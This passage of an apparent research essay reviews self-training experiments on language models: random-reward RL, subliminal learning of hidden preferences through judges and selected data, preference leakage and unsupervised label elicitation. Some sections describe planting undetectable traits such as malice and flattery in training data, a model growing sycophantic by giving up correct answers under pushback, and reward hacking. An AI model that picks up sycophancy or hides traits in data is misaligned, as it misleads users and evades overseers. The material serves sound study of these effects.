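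Even that depends on the number of runs. At the last mid-training checkpoint, the best of the first eight random runs ended at 23.5%, hardly above where it started. The team later added 24 more, and two of those reached 75.5% and 78%. Nearly half of the 32 runs ended at 5% or below. A researcher who stopped at eight runs would have concluded that random rewards couldn't help this checkpoint, while reporting only the best of the 32 would have made them look very effective.

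Good results also tend not to last. Of the 96 random runs in mid-training, 35 scored at least 50% at some scheduled test, but only 15 still did at the end. In an earlier experiment, the team used correct rewards for 50 steps and random ones for the other 450. One run scored 90.5% after 100 steps and 3% at the end. Random rewards can erase what a model has just learned from a real filter, so they are evidently not a neutral baseline for measuring other training.

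The timing of the third stage is also somewhat suspicious. OLMo-2's mid-training data includes worked arithmetic problems in the style of GSM8K, and even GSM8K's own training problems. Random rewards began to have large effects just after the developers started adding this text. It may be right to say that the ability came from "pretraining", but that pretraining included material the developers deliberately chose to improve arithmetic.

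### What the score leaves out

Each problem included an instruction to put the final answer on a separate line after four hash signs. The main scoring program also accepted a number that appeared elsewhere in the answer, while a stricter program accepted only a number on the requested line. Under the stricter program, all 15 successful random runs fell below 50%, and 11 fell to zero.

The models got better at arithmetic, or at least at stating a correct number, but most of them stopped following the instruction about format. This is a mixed result for a test of whether a base model contains an assistant, because an assistant should also follow instructions. Correct rewards would not necessarily have prevented the format problem, because the program that gave them was also lenient.

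The scores before training depend on how much of the output is graded. Like GPT-3 in the Self-Instruct experiments, some of these checkpoints answer the question and then write another one, and the lenient program may take its number from that extra text. When the team graded only the text before the next invented question, the checkpoint from the end of pretraining scored 41.5% instead of 2.5%. The first mid-training checkpoint scored 14.5%, so the ranking of the two checkpoints reversed.

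Some of the 79.5-point gain from correct rewards must therefore have come from learning to stop, or to put the right number where the program would find it. The base model was already much better at the arithmetic than one would infer from the 2.5% figure, yet random rewards produced only a small gain, so a poor result under random rewards is weak evidence that an ability is missing.

### Identical samples, identical coin tosses

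According to the strength explanation, better models gain more because they write better samples. Mao and colleagues tested this by varying the model that writes the samples separately from the model that trains on them. They took the checkpoint from the end of pretraining and the first one from mid-training, and had each write four answers to each of 500 problems. They then trained both checkpoints on each set of answers, using the same coin tosses for both. They repeated the procedure 16 times with new answers and new tosses.

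The pretraining checkpoint gained 0.6 points on average when trained on its own answers, and the mid-training checkpoint gained 4.5 when trained on those same answers. When both were trained on the mid-training checkpoint's answers, the pretraining checkpoint gained 2.9 points and the mid-training checkpoint gained 13.7. In one run, the mid-training checkpoint reached 80% by training on the pretraining checkpoint's answers, while the pretraining checkpoint never finished above 9.5% when trained on its own answers.

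The samples and rewards were identical within each pair, so the difference between the two learners must come from their starting weights. The self-training argument depends on this kind of evidence, but few experiments provide it.

However, the statistics support a more modest claim than the averages do. It is fairly well established that the mid-training checkpoint's score changes more, but not that it improves more often. The team planned six comparisons in advance, and only one remained significant after correction for multiple testing. That comparison concerned the size of the change in either direction, which averaged 13.6 points for the mid-training checkpoint and 1.8 for the pretraining checkpoint when they trained on the pretraining checkpoint's answers. Under the alternative scoring, the pretraining checkpoint's score also changed a lot, mostly downward, from 41.5% to averages of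 28.8% and 21.2%.

### What the prompt supplies

Choosing samples by coin toss removes the filter's information about correctness but keeps the information in the prompt. To test how much the prompt matters, Mao and colleagues trained the last mid-training checkpoint, which scored 20.5% beforehand, on strings of random tokens instead of arithmetic questions. In one condition, the random tokens still came with the usual instruction to solve the math problem, show the reasoning and mark the final answer; in the other, the prompt contained only random tokens. They then tested both models on real problems with the instruction.

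With the instruction, the 32 runs ended with scores from 0% to 68.5%. Without it, every test during training scored between 14.5% and 23%. In both conditions, there was no mathematics to learn and the rewards were equally uninformative. Adding a sentence or two of instructions, plus labels for the question and answer, led to the large changes in score.

The 68.5% is the best of 32 runs. The average with the instruction was 17.5%, slightly worse than with no training, and eight runs ended at 5% or below. Half of the runs with the instruction changed by more than ten points, compared with none of the runs without it, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance. But only four improved by that much, and the difference between four and none is not statistically significant. The nonsense strings also differed slightly between the two conditions, because the team had removed digits and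 words such as "answer" and "solve" from the strings without the instruction. The team concludes that task cues matter but does not claim to have isolated the effect of the instruction itself.

Unrelated questions did as well as nonsense. One of 16 runs reached 86.5% with exam questions from non-mathematical subjects placed under the math instruction, without answer choices. Qwen2.5-7B scored between 0% and 91.5% with nonsense and the instruction, and between 43% and 51% with nonsense alone.

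Presumably the instruction leads the model to write text that looks like a worked solution, and random updates then strengthen or weaken the ways it writes solutions. Without the instruction, the updates act on text that has little to do with arithmetic. In either case, a person has decided which of the model's behaviors the random rewards will affect. That choice is outside information, and a random-reward control doesn't remove it because the control run uses the same prompts as the real one.

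### Narrow and broad sets of prompts

If the prompts determine which habits random rewards disturb, their variety should matter too. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* tests this by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards between 0 and 1 on either 100 mathematics problems or 10,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. Training on the mathematics problems reproduced the gains that Shao and colleagues had found. With the more varied chatbot prompts, the model barely improved on the MATH benchmark and got worse at problems from the AMC, a school mathematics competition.

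The same team gave random rewards to OLMo 3. Its most detailed tests used a version that had already been fine-tuned on demonstrations and was therefore not a base model. When the prompts were 10,000 tasks in mathematics, coding and instruction following, the model's outputs became increasingly random, and at around step 400 its scores for arithmetic, general knowledge and instruction following all collapsed. When the prompts were 100 mathematics problems, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 86% to about 32%, but general knowledge fell only from about 65% to 62% and instruction following from about 79% to 77%.

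The team argues that repeating a few prompts makes a model more certain of whatever it already tends to answer. On this account, Qwen improved because its tendencies in mathematics were good, and OLMo 3 declined because its tendencies were not. This fits the entropy measurements, which show OLMo 3's outputs becoming slightly more predictable on the narrow set. But a model that gets 86% of GSM8K right doesn't seem to have bad tendencies in arithmetic, and becoming more certain of its usual answers should not have lowered its score by 54 points. The strength explanation has the same problem, since it predicts gains for a model this accurate. Perhaps the 100 training problems were much harder for OLMo 3 than GSM8K, or perhaps its scores fell for a reason more related to answer format.

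The two sets differ in size as well as breadth. The model trains on each prompt many times when there are 100, but only a few times when there are 10,000. The team regards the repetition as part of the mechanism, which may be right, but an experiment with 10,000 mathematics problems would have separated the effect of repetition from that of breadth.

The instruction-following scores are the most interesting for the self-training test, because following instructions is closer to being an assistant than doing arithmetic is. Random rewards preserved instruction following when the prompts didn't include it and destroyed it when they did. A researcher who applied random rewards to conversations and got a worse assistant could not conclude that the base model lacked an assistant, because the random rewards might have destroyed it.

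### Reading a random baseline

The obvious way to use the control is to subtract its gain from the gain with correct rewards. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 29.1 points with correct rewards and 21.4 with random ones, so correctness seems to account for 7.7 points, about a quarter of the gain. For OLMo-2 at the end of pretraining, the same subtraction gives 75.2 of the 79.5 points gained, or 95%. Both filters checked final answers to mathematics problems, so how much a filter teaches evidently depends on more than the filter itself.

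Subtraction also assumes that the two contributions add up, which they may not. If random and correct rewards both teach a model to use code more often, the correct rewards could have produced that part of the gain on their own. In the Qwen case, the 7.7 points are then what correctness adds once the model already uses code more often, and a poor estimate of what the correct rewards did in their own run. The comparison also requires runs that differ only in their rewards. Mao and colleagues' random runs included a small extra training term that their correct-reward runs lacked, so some of the difference may come from that term.

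Any improvement in the random run can come from a mix of memorized answers, a change in format, a side effect of the algorithm, task cues in the prompt, luck and ability the base model already had. Further controls can separate some of these sources. Prompting the untrained model better shows how much of the improvement needed no training, testing on new problems reduces the role of memorization, and removing the task from the prompt shows what the instruction contributed. Many repetitions are essential, and the average matters more than the best run.

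In tests of manners, random selection should be easier to interpret than random rewards, because it favors neither polite nor rude samples. After a round of training on randomly selected samples, the half-rude model would still be rude about half the time, so if training with a real filter makes it always polite, the filter caused the shift. Lee and Liang's run without a judge, which left their model worse at coding, was close to such a baseline, because keeping every sample gives the same mix, on average, as keeping a random share.

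The same control could mislead badly in a case like Self-Align, whose lenient filter kept 71% of the answers. Training on a random 71% would probably have produced much the same assistant. That wouldn't show that the assistant came from pretraining, because the principles and exemplars in the prompt would have shaped the randomly selected answers too.

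## Judges that pass on a preference the samples never mention

A random filter has no preferences, but an ordinary judge has many, some left over from its own pretraining, and most concern things the samples never mention. These preferences can still reach the model that trains on the samples. In several recent experiments, judges instructed to love cats scored only lists of numbers, and the models trained on those lists picked up the preference, though usually only barely.

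### Subliminal learning

In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from training data that show no sign of it. Cloud and colleagues introduced the standard experiment in 2025. They gave a teacher model a system prompt (a standing instruction that comes before the user's message) telling it to love owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. They threw out every answer that contained anything but numbers, then trained a second copy of the original model, the student, on the rest. When they asked the student for its favorite animal, it said "owl" far more often than it had before training.

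Numbers can carry the trait because an instruction to love owls slightly changes the probability of everything the model writes, including which number comes next. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, prove that with unlimited data and under mild conditions, the instruction that produced the number lists fits them better than any other instruction would. Whether a student picks up the trait also depends on how it is trained. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, trained students on 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher. The student named cats as its favorite animal 87% of the time when training changed only a tiny adapter, and 3% of the time when training changed all its weights.

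In these experiments the teacher writes the training text, and a list of numbers can carry hundreds of bits of information. In a self-training test, the judge can only choose among the student's own samples, so it can't pass on information by writing the text itself.

### A judge that only picks

Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, tested whether the choice alone is enough. Student and judge were separate copies of Qwen 2.5 7B, and the procedure had four steps:

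1. The student, with no special instruction, writes five continuations for each list of numbers.
2. The judge computes the log-probability of each continuation twice, once with a system prompt about loving the target animal and once with a neutral one. The first figure minus the second is the score.
3. The continuation with the highest score becomes the preferred one, and the continuation with the lowest score becomes the rejected one.
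4. The student trains on the preferred continuations alone, or on the pairs. For pairs the team used direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred text more probable and the rejected text less so.

A swapped run used the same pairs with the labels reversed. In a control run, a neutral judge picked the continuations it gave the highest and lowest probability. The team then asked each trained model, in many phrasings, to choose its favorite from five animals, and measured the probability it gave each option. The table shows how far the preference for the target animal moved from the control, in points on this measure.

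| Target animal | Fine-tuning, normal | Fine-tuning, swapped | DPO, normal | DPO, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | +0.90 | −0.32 | +5.47 | −7.87 |
| Lion | +1.98 | −0.28 | +9.51 | −3.73 |
| Panda | +1.04 | −0.31 | +0.29 | −1.07 |

All twelve shifts had the expected sign. The student generated every number in both runs, so only the filter changed, and the two filters differed only in their preference for an animal that no sample mentions. But the effect was small in the fine-tuning runs, which are the closest to an ordinary self-training test. DPO had a much larger effect for cats and lions, presumably because it also uses the rejected lists, but almost no effect for pandas.

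A second round, with new lists from the trained models, widened the gap between the normal and swapped fine-tuning runs for every animal, as one would expect from repeated filtering. For lions, the gap grew from 2.26 to 3.72 points. But with DPO, the second round narrowed all three gaps, and the one for pandas nearly vanished.

I would trust the pattern of signs more than any single figure. The margins of error that Magistrali and colleagues report are about what 50 test questions would produce on their own, so they don't cover differences between training runs, which were very large in the experiments with random rewards. Each comparison can also carry more than the one bit they describe, since picking an ordered pair out of five lists can supply up to 4.3 bits.

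The judge in this experiment never wrote a verdict, but most judges in practice do, so the team also tried one that read two continuations and said which better reflected its "inner preferences". They then compared the normal and swapped models question by question. If the preference had passed to the student, the normal model should have favored the target animal more than the swapped model did on well over half of the questions. It did so on 0% of questions for cats, 12% for lions and 34% for pandas.

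The team takes this as a sign that written verdicts resist the effect. That seems too generous, because 0% is far from the 50% that no effect would give. Something about the choices or the training runs moved the two models apart in the wrong direction. When the judge had been fine-tuned to like the animal and also had the system prompt, the figures were 2%, 84% and 62%. A judge that writes verdicts may well pass something on, but nobody could predict what from these results.

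### The judge's whole score as the reward

Subtracting the neutral judge's score removes everything the two judges have in common, such as a preference for tidy lists. Real filters rarely do this, and the common part is large. It made up 96% to 99.6% of the judges' effect in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026). That paper used the judge's full score as the reward, so the preference for an animal had to compete with everything else the judge responded to.

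The students were Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B, two small models already trained to follow instructions, so neither was a base model. The judge was a copy of the student from before the run, given a favorite animal through a system prompt or fine-tuning. The student wrote lists of invented words or of numbers such as 4.27, under rules that excluded the animals' names. It made eight attempts at each prompt, and the reward for each list was the judge's log-probability for it. Training ran for 80 updates of group relative policy optimization.

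A student in such a run changes for many reasons that have nothing to do with animals. It learns the format, for instance, and drifts toward its most typical outputs. Kim and Choi therefore gave every run a twin with the same starting weights and the same prompts, whose judge preferred a different animal. Let B be the log-probability of the first animal's name minus that of the second, averaged over 40 unfinished answers about preferences. The transfer is

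S = ½ × (change in B under the first judge − change in B under the second)

Any movement the twins share cancels out. Without this cancellation, the effect would have been very hard to see, because the shared movement varied 1.4 to 8.5 times as much as the transfer.

Kim and Choi tested 48 combinations, or cells, of two students, two ways of instilling the preference, two kinds of list and six pairs of animals. Nearly all the cells had 8 to 28 pairs of runs. Two cells were dropped because the students broke the rules for the lists too often. Of the remaining 46, 17 showed transfer at a 5% false-discovery rate, meaning that about one in twenty such findings should be a false alarm. All 17 moved in the judge's direction, and six of them involved only numbers.

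The effect is real but tiny. S is typically about 0.035, which makes the ratio of the two names' probabilities about 1.07 times as high in one twin as in the other. If one twin gives both names equal probability, the other favors the first by 51.7 to 48.3. Kim and Choi sampled answers in twelve cells, and only two showed a shift toward the judge's animal. The shift was roughly one or two percentage points between the twins, and neither result is statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

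For comparison, raising a base model's politeness from 2% to 50% multiplies the odds by 49, which would take more than fifty shifts of this size in a row. A hidden preference of this strength can't explain why an assistant emerges from a self-training test, though it might explain a slight leaning in the assistant's tastes. Judges told to like rude, harsh or persuasive answers also slightly shifted how some students rated their own manner. It is unknown whether larger models and longer runs would show larger effects.

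### Four places where the preference can get lost

Kim and Choi divide the route from judge to student into four stages, and use them to explain why so many cells showed nothing:

- Emission: the animal has to affect the judge's scores. It did so in 45 of the 46 cells. Judges of invented words favored strings that shared letters with their animal's name, and judges of numbers leaned toward larger or smaller ones, depending on the animal.
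- Absorption: the samples that the judge favors must also be ones that push this particular student toward the animal.
- Transfer: the push has to accumulate over the whole run. In some cells it reversed partway, because the student had changed and was writing different samples.
- Behavior: the shift has to reach the words the student would actually say. In one cell the transfer was twice as large as in another but left the student's choices alone, because it missed the capitalized singular form ("Sloth") with which a direct answer begins.

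The first update shows how judge and student combine. To a first approximation,

change in B ≈ η · (sum over all samples c of A(c) · k(c))

where η is the learning rate, A(c) is the advantage that the judge's score gives sample c within its group, and k(c) is how much the sample's probability rises when the model moves toward naming the first animal. A comes from the judge and k from the student. A judge can have a strong preference and still move nothing, if the samples it favors are ones whose k averages zero.

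To confirm that the scores were responsible, Kim and Choi split each reward into the average of the two judges' scores and the part on which they differed, then trained without the second part. In the two cells they tested, this removed the transfer, although the students changed just as much overall. The test mainly rules out some other difference between the runs, because no systematic gap between the twins can remain once both receive the same reward. A more informative variation replaced the eight scores with their ranks. This made no detectable difference, so a filter that only puts samples in order can also pass on a preference.

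Much of the judge's effect evidently comes simply from having the animal's name in its prompt, so "preference" may be the wrong word for what it passes on. When the system prompt said "You hate" instead of "You love", the judges mostly kept their leaning toward larger or smaller numbers. When both judges read about the same two animals, with only "like" and "dislike" exchanged, the animal's effect on the scores fell to a fifth or less. The wording of any instruction to a judge could likewise tilt its scores a little.

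The choice of judge mattered most. Kim and Choi detected no transfer in any condition where the judge came from the other model family, or in 16 tests with larger judges, some from the student's own family. These judges' favorite animal still affected their scores, but on different samples. The effects on scores correlated at 0.12 or less with those for the student's own judge. These results don't rule out transfer, but the pooled effect was clearly weaker.

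This complicates the self-training test. A researcher who wants to exclude outside information will naturally have the model judge itself, as Lee and Liang did, but that setup passes on stray preferences most easily.

### How faint correlations add up

The same kind of selection works on ordinary text. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, introduce logit-linear selection, which starts from an existing preference dataset, a collection of prompts that each come with a preferred and a rejected answer. The researcher writes a system prompt s for the behavior to instill, and a selector model scores each pair:

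score = [log P(r⁺ | p, s) − log P(r⁻ | p, s)] − [log P(r⁺ | p) − log P(r⁻ | p)]

Here p is the prompt, r⁺ the preferred answer and r⁻ the rejected one. Suppose the selector gives the two answers log-probabilities of −41 and −43 without the system prompt, a lead of 2 for the preferred answer. With the system prompt they become −40 and −44, a lead of 4. The score is 2, the amount by which the system prompt increased the lead. The student then trains on the highest-scoring pairs, without the system prompt. Magistrali and colleagues used a similar method. They also compared log-probabilities with and without the bias and paired the two extremes.

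Selecting data in this way can give a student a fondness for an animal. According to *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, it can also change the language the student replies in. When the system prompt asks for Spanish, a student trained on selected data that contain no Spanish can learn to answer in Spanish.

The explanation is geometric. Aden-Ali and colleagues start from the hypothesis that a model's log-probabilities have a simple structure:

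log P(r | p, s) ≈ ψ(p, r) · φ(s)

Each prompt-answer pair has a vector ψ, each system prompt has a vector φ, and their dot product approximates the answer's log-probability. Around 10,000 dimensions capture much of the structure, which is very few given how many texts there are. The effect of a system prompt is then a direction, v = φ(s) − φ(no system prompt). If the system prompt is about owls, an answer about tax returns is unrelated to it, but the answer's vector will almost never be exactly perpendicular to v and will instead point slightly along v or slightly against it.

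In a random selection, these small components mostly cancel. If they follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one unit, the components of 10,000 random examples typically add up to about 100 units in either direction. If the selector keeps only examples with a positive component, the average is about 0.8 units, and 10,000 of them add up to about 8,000. The total is about eighty times as large, though no single example looks unusual. Training moves the model in the direction of the total, so it behaves as though it had been given the system prompt.

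Syla and Li (2026), in lecture notes on a talk by Abhishek Shetty, one of the method's inventors, describe such experiments as "eliciting or amplifying behavioral tendencies that were already latent in the model". Defenders of the self-training test will welcome this conclusion. Syla and Li have some evidence for it, because the simple structure is absent from a model with random weights and appears during pretraining. A model must also have an owl direction before it can move along it.

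But the same model also has a direction for Spanish and another for an evil ruler, and the selector determines which one the training follows. This case is like the half-rude model, except that nobody can tell from the kept answers which direction the filter selects for.

Logit-linear selection also works across model families, where Kim and Choi's judges failed. Hu and colleagues had a small OLMo 2 model select 25,000 of 740,000 pairs for flattery or for malice, and the selected pairs made students from other families more flattering or malicious than random pairs did. One likely reason is that different models interpret ordinary sentences far more similarly than invented syllables. The answers may also contain faint traces of the trait. Feng and colleagues note that readers can often find such traces in a related experiment, where a biased teacher answers everyday requests, and that some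 researchers attribute the transfer between models to them. The student did not write these answers, so the results are not self-training tests, but they show how the effects of selection accumulate.

### What reading the kept samples can miss

Reading the samples a filter kept is a weak way to check what it taught. Finding no flattery in them, for example, is weak evidence that the filter didn't teach any. The check is especially weak in a self-training test because the model also writes every kept sample without the filter, and a hidden preference only changes how often each kind of sample appears. A researcher could discover Kim and Choi's number bias by comparing the average number in high-scoring and low-scoring lists, but only if they thought to compare number size.

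*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger example in the commercial-style training pipeline of OLMo 3, whose developers publish the data from each training stage. The model gave up a correct answer when the user merely objected to it 12% of the time before the DPO stage and 32% of the time after. Most of the increase came from a part of the data in which a large Qwen3 model wrote every preferred answer and a very small one wrote every rejected answer. The large model gives in to users 22.5 times as often as the small one.

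Almost nothing in the data shows a model giving in to the user. A search of the whole dataset found only eleven conversations in which the user corrects a fact, and the model did not give up a right answer under pressure in any of them. An AI judge found agreement with the user's stance in 5.9% of the preferred answers and 6.4% of the rejected ones. When Blank and colleagues trained on the pairs from the two Qwen3 models, the student gave in 35% of the time, compared with 0.6% when they reversed the labels. Removing the 60,000 examples that a detection method ranked as most responsible did not reduce the behavior. Blank and colleagues conclude that the signal is spread thinly over the whole dataset.

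Here other models wrote the answers, which could pass on much more of the trait than a judge choosing among the student's own samples. The twenty-point rise therefore doesn't show how much a judge alone could pass on. The failure of inspection does apply to judges, because selecting samples by a faint correlation also spreads the signal thinly across them.

Hu and colleagues' method, SALVE, searches for the system prompt that would make the whole dataset most probable, instead of reading samples one at a time. It first adjusts numerical vectors that stand in for a system prompt, then has the model put them into words, keeping the sentences that fit the data best. On number lists from animal-loving teachers, 18 of 20 recovered prompts named the right animal, while seven standard prompt-search methods never did. SALVE also worked on data from which students had learned almost nothing. For the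 flattery and malice data, at least one of three attempts usually described the trait, and random pairs almost always gave generic prompts.

The recovered prompts can also contain invented content, as when one about flattery included material about carbohydrates. All the datasets were built to contain a hidden trait. A single prompt may describe only the strongest trait, so SALVE could miss a weak preference in a filter that mainly favors helpful answers.

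Finding no change after training a student doesn't show that the data is free of the preference either, since the result depends on the settings. In their tests of logit-linear selection, Feng and colleagues found that the effect was stronger with more distinct examples and with a larger penalty for moving away from the starting model, though one might hope such a penalty would weaken it. They suggest that a simple preference is an easy way to fit the data when the model can't change much.

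Kim and Choi propose checking the judge before training. The researcher tells one copy of the judge to hold a trait and another to hold its opposite, has both score a pool of the student's samples, and measures whether the difference in their scores would influence the student. This gives a useful warning, but only about traits the researcher thought to name, and it requires access to the judge's probabilities and the student's weights.

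### A judge that grades its own student

A judge's preferences can also distort the measurement after training. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) show that judges favor students trained on data from a related model. They fine-tuned copies of the base models Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B on answers from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 or Llama 3.3, then had the same three models compare the students' answers in pairs.

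The leakage score measures how much better a student does when its own teacher is the judge. Suppose GPT-4o prefers its own student to Gemini's in 60% of comparisons, while Gemini prefers GPT-4o's student in 40%. GPT-4o's student then wins 50% on average, and its 60% win rate with its own teacher is 20% higher than that. The score averages this excess over both students. It was 23.6% for the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini but about zero for those of GPT-4o and Llama, so not every pair of judges has the problem.

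For the first pair, Li and colleagues varied how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the data. The leakage score was about 20% when one had learned from the other, 8.9% when they came from the same series, and 2.8% when they shared only a developer's wider model family. Leakage was lowest on mathematical questions and higher on subjective ones, such as writing tasks, which is a problem for tests of manners. The judges could not reliably recognize answers from models trained on their outputs, so asking a judge whether it is biased would not help. Style and formatting seem to account for much of the effect, since rewriting the answers to remove either one roughly halved a score of 17.5%.

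The judge in a self-training test writes none of the training data, so the closest comparison is the condition where the related model only chose between pairs of answers. The score in that condition fell to 5.2%. That is modest, but it came from a single pair of judges, and many rounds of filtering would give a student more chances to learn what its judge rewards.

If the same judge filters the samples and grades the final model, some of the measured recovery may only be a match to the judge's preferred style. Researchers can check this without retraining by having people or a judge from an unrelated model family grade the same answers.

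## Filters built from the base model itself

A judge from another model family adds preferences from that family's pretraining, so changing judges doesn't make a filter neutral. Defenders of the self-training test can instead build the filter from the base model. If the same weights write the samples and choose among them, a model that starts out rude half the time and ends up polite must already have had some preference for politeness.

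This reply is very strong if information is counted in bits. The base model, the prompts, the program and its random numbers together determine every label, so someone who had all of them could compute the labels in advance and would learn nothing from seeing them. Any outside information must therefore come from the prompts, the instructions, the program, or the researcher's choices about them. Self-Rewarding Language Models comes close to this design but begins with training on human-written conversations.

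### Majority vote and confidence

The simplest filter built from the base model is a majority vote. A program samples, say, 64 answers to a mathematics problem, treats the most common final number as correct, and keeps the samples that reach it. Suppose the model gives the right answer 40% of the time and each of six wrong answers 10% of the time. The right answer gets about 26 votes and each wrong answer about six, so training on the kept samples pushes accuracy on that problem toward 100% without an answer key. If the model instead gives the right answer 30% of the time and one wrong answer 50% of the time, the wrong answer wins the vote about 96% of the time, and training then eliminates the right one.

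Voting only works if a program can tell when two answers are the same, which is possible for numbers but not for open-ended writing such as letters. Confidence filters avoid this problem by scoring each sample on the model's confidence, measured by the average log-probability of its tokens or the entropy of its next-token probabilities. This helps when confidence correlates with quality. But repetitive text is also very predictable, so a model can raise its score by repeating itself, without improving.

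*Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports that rewards based on votes or low entropy have shown early promise but lead to reward hacking and collapse in longer training. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) notes that the studies of low entropy mostly used mathematics or coding problems and particular Qwen models. Random rewards also raised scores in the Qwen family, so the gains in those studies are weak evidence that low entropy is a good filter.

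### Sharpening whole answers

Another approach is to sample from a sharpened version of the model's own distribution, in which each complete answer y has a probability proportional to

p(y)^α, with α above 1

With α = 2, an answer that was three times as probable as another becomes nine times as probable. A filter would have the same effect if it kept each sample with a chance proportional to the model's own probability for it, because p times p is p². If every round used the newest model's probabilities, the exponent would rise from 2 to 4 to 8.

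Sharpening whole answers differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens one token at a time. Suppose a model starts an answer with A 60% of the time and with B 40%. After A it chooses evenly among six endings, and after B it always writes the same ending. A temperature of 0.25 raises the first token's probabilities to the fourth power before rescaling them, so the model starts with A 84% of the time. Doing the same to the probabilities of whole answers gives the single answer that starts with B a probability of 98%.

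No program can list every possible answer, so Karan and Du (2025) use Metropolis–Hastings sampling, a standard method for drawing from a distribution that is hard to compute directly. The program repeatedly proposes a change to its current answer, then accepts or rejects the change based on the probabilities of the old and new answers. The method changes no weights, so any gain must come from the model, the prompt and the choice of α. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) lists it among the methods that have matched fine-tuning on true labels. Huang and colleagues' sharpening theory extends the idea to self-training, with the model's own log-probability as the score. Training then does the search in advance, so a single sample is likely to score highly.

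This supports the view that mathematical ability comes from pretraining, but it is less helpful for finding a hidden assistant. Suppose a base model is polite 2% of the time and has as many ways of being polite as of being rude. Sharpening with α = 2 would make it polite in about one answer in 2,400. Majority votes and confidence scores also tend to strengthen whatever is already common. To make a mostly rude model polite, the filter has to use the model's ability to recognize politeness, even though the model rarely writes politely, and this requires asking it a question.

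### Labels that predict one another

Wen and colleagues ask the base model to label claims as true or false. A claim might be that a proposed solution to a math problem is correct, or that one response is more helpful and harmless than another. Their algorithm, internal coherence maximization (ICM), looks for a set of labels D with a high score

U(D) = w · P(D) − I(D)

P(D) is the mutual predictability of the labels. For each claim, the program puts the other labeled claims in the prompt, reads off the log-probability the base model gives to this claim's label, and adds up the results. I(D) counts contradictions, such as two different answers to one problem that are both labeled true, and w sets the balance between the two terms. The search works as follows:

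1. Give a few claims, typically eight, random labels.
2. Pick another claim, give it the label the base model finds more probable in view of the rest, and repair any contradictions.
3. Accept the change if U rises. If U falls, accept it with a probability that shrinks with the size of the fall and as the search goes on.
4. Repeat, then use the finished labels as examples in a prompt or fine-tune the base model on them.

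An example from Wen and colleagues shows why this might find true labels. It has four claims: lying is more harmless than honesty, honesty is more harmless than lying, and the same two claims about cheating on software tests and writing correct code. Given a label that honesty is more harmless than lying, the model will also predict that correct code is more harmless than cheating. The opposite labels are consistent too, but the model gives them a lower probability because it has learned what "harmless" means.

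The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3.1 base models after fine-tuning on labels from different sources. The reference labels are the true ones, except for the helpfulness task, where human annotators provided them.

| Task | ICM labels | Reference labels | GPT-4o labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math solutions | 77.0% | 78.1% | 75.1% |
| Common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% | 81.9% |
| Helpful and harmless responses | 68.0% | 65.5% | 65.2% |
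| Gender of a blog's author | 79.7% | 80.5% | 77.0% |

For the helpfulness task, each human label came from one annotator, while each test label was the majority vote of four people, so ICM may have done better partly because individual annotators are noisy. On the last task, human annotators reached only 60%, so the model could not have learned to reach 80% from their labels.

Wen and colleagues also tried prompt examples whose labels were as accurate as ICM's but had errors placed at random, and these worked substantially worse. ICM's labels seem to help because they fit the model's existing concept of the task, even where they are wrong, as a defender of the self-training test would expect.

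In another test, the team secretly preferred poems that mentioned the sun but asked the model only which of two poems was better. ICM did no better than guessing. This filter evidently doesn't teach an arbitrary preference that appears in neither the question nor the base model.

### An assistant trained without human labels

The same team then trained an assistant from Claude 4 Sonnet. They made 5,000 comparisons of the form "Output A is more helpful, harmless, and honest than Output B" and had the pretrained model label them. Because the outputs were too long to fit into one prompt, this version of ICM split the data into parts, fine-tuned the model on all but one part, and used the fine-tuned model to relabel the part left out. The team then trained a reward model on the final labels and used it for 250,000 episodes of reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and instruction-following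 tasks.

For comparison, the team trained a second assistant with a reward model based on Anthropic's production-grade human labels. A Claude 4 Opus reward model scored both assistants about equally on average. The assistant trained without human labels did better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and coding. It also learned about 2.5 times as fast on chat.

This is probably the best evidence for the defenders' reply. The preferences that separated good answers from bad came from a pretrained model, and they were about as useful for training as those of paid annotators. But the Sonnet reward model trained on 5,000 human comparisons was more accurate on average than the ICM version. On two difficult sets it reached 66%, while most of the other reward models were close to chance.

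The direction also came from outside the base model, through the sentence about helpfulness, which has 60 characters, or 480 bits as plain text, and names the three qualities the assistant should have. Changing "more" to "less" would be an informative filter swap, since SALMON's reward model could follow a principle or its opposite. Wen and colleagues still expect people to write the principles and check that the model interprets them as intended.

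The 2026 paper *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* applies the method to moral judgments. ICM labeled 4,000 examples, and a Mistral reward model trained on them then labeled the remaining data. The final reward model agreed with the reference judgments 71.3% to 75.4% of the time, close to the rate for a reward model trained on human labels. An assistant trained with it won 71.7% of its comparisons with the human-supervised assistant.

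### Simpler methods and a leaking rule

ICM's elaborate search may not be necessary. In *eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tested simpler ways to close the gap between an unaided base model and one prompted with many correctly labeled examples. Putting a few randomly labeled examples in the prompt closed 53% to 93% of the gap, depending on the dataset. The labels contained no information about the answers, but the examples showed the model the type of question and the format of the answer.

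They then had the model label examples, removed contradictions, and put the results into the next prompt. Two rounds closed 83% to 100% of the gap. The fine-tuning version closed 91% to 99% of the corresponding gap to a model fine-tuned on correct labels.

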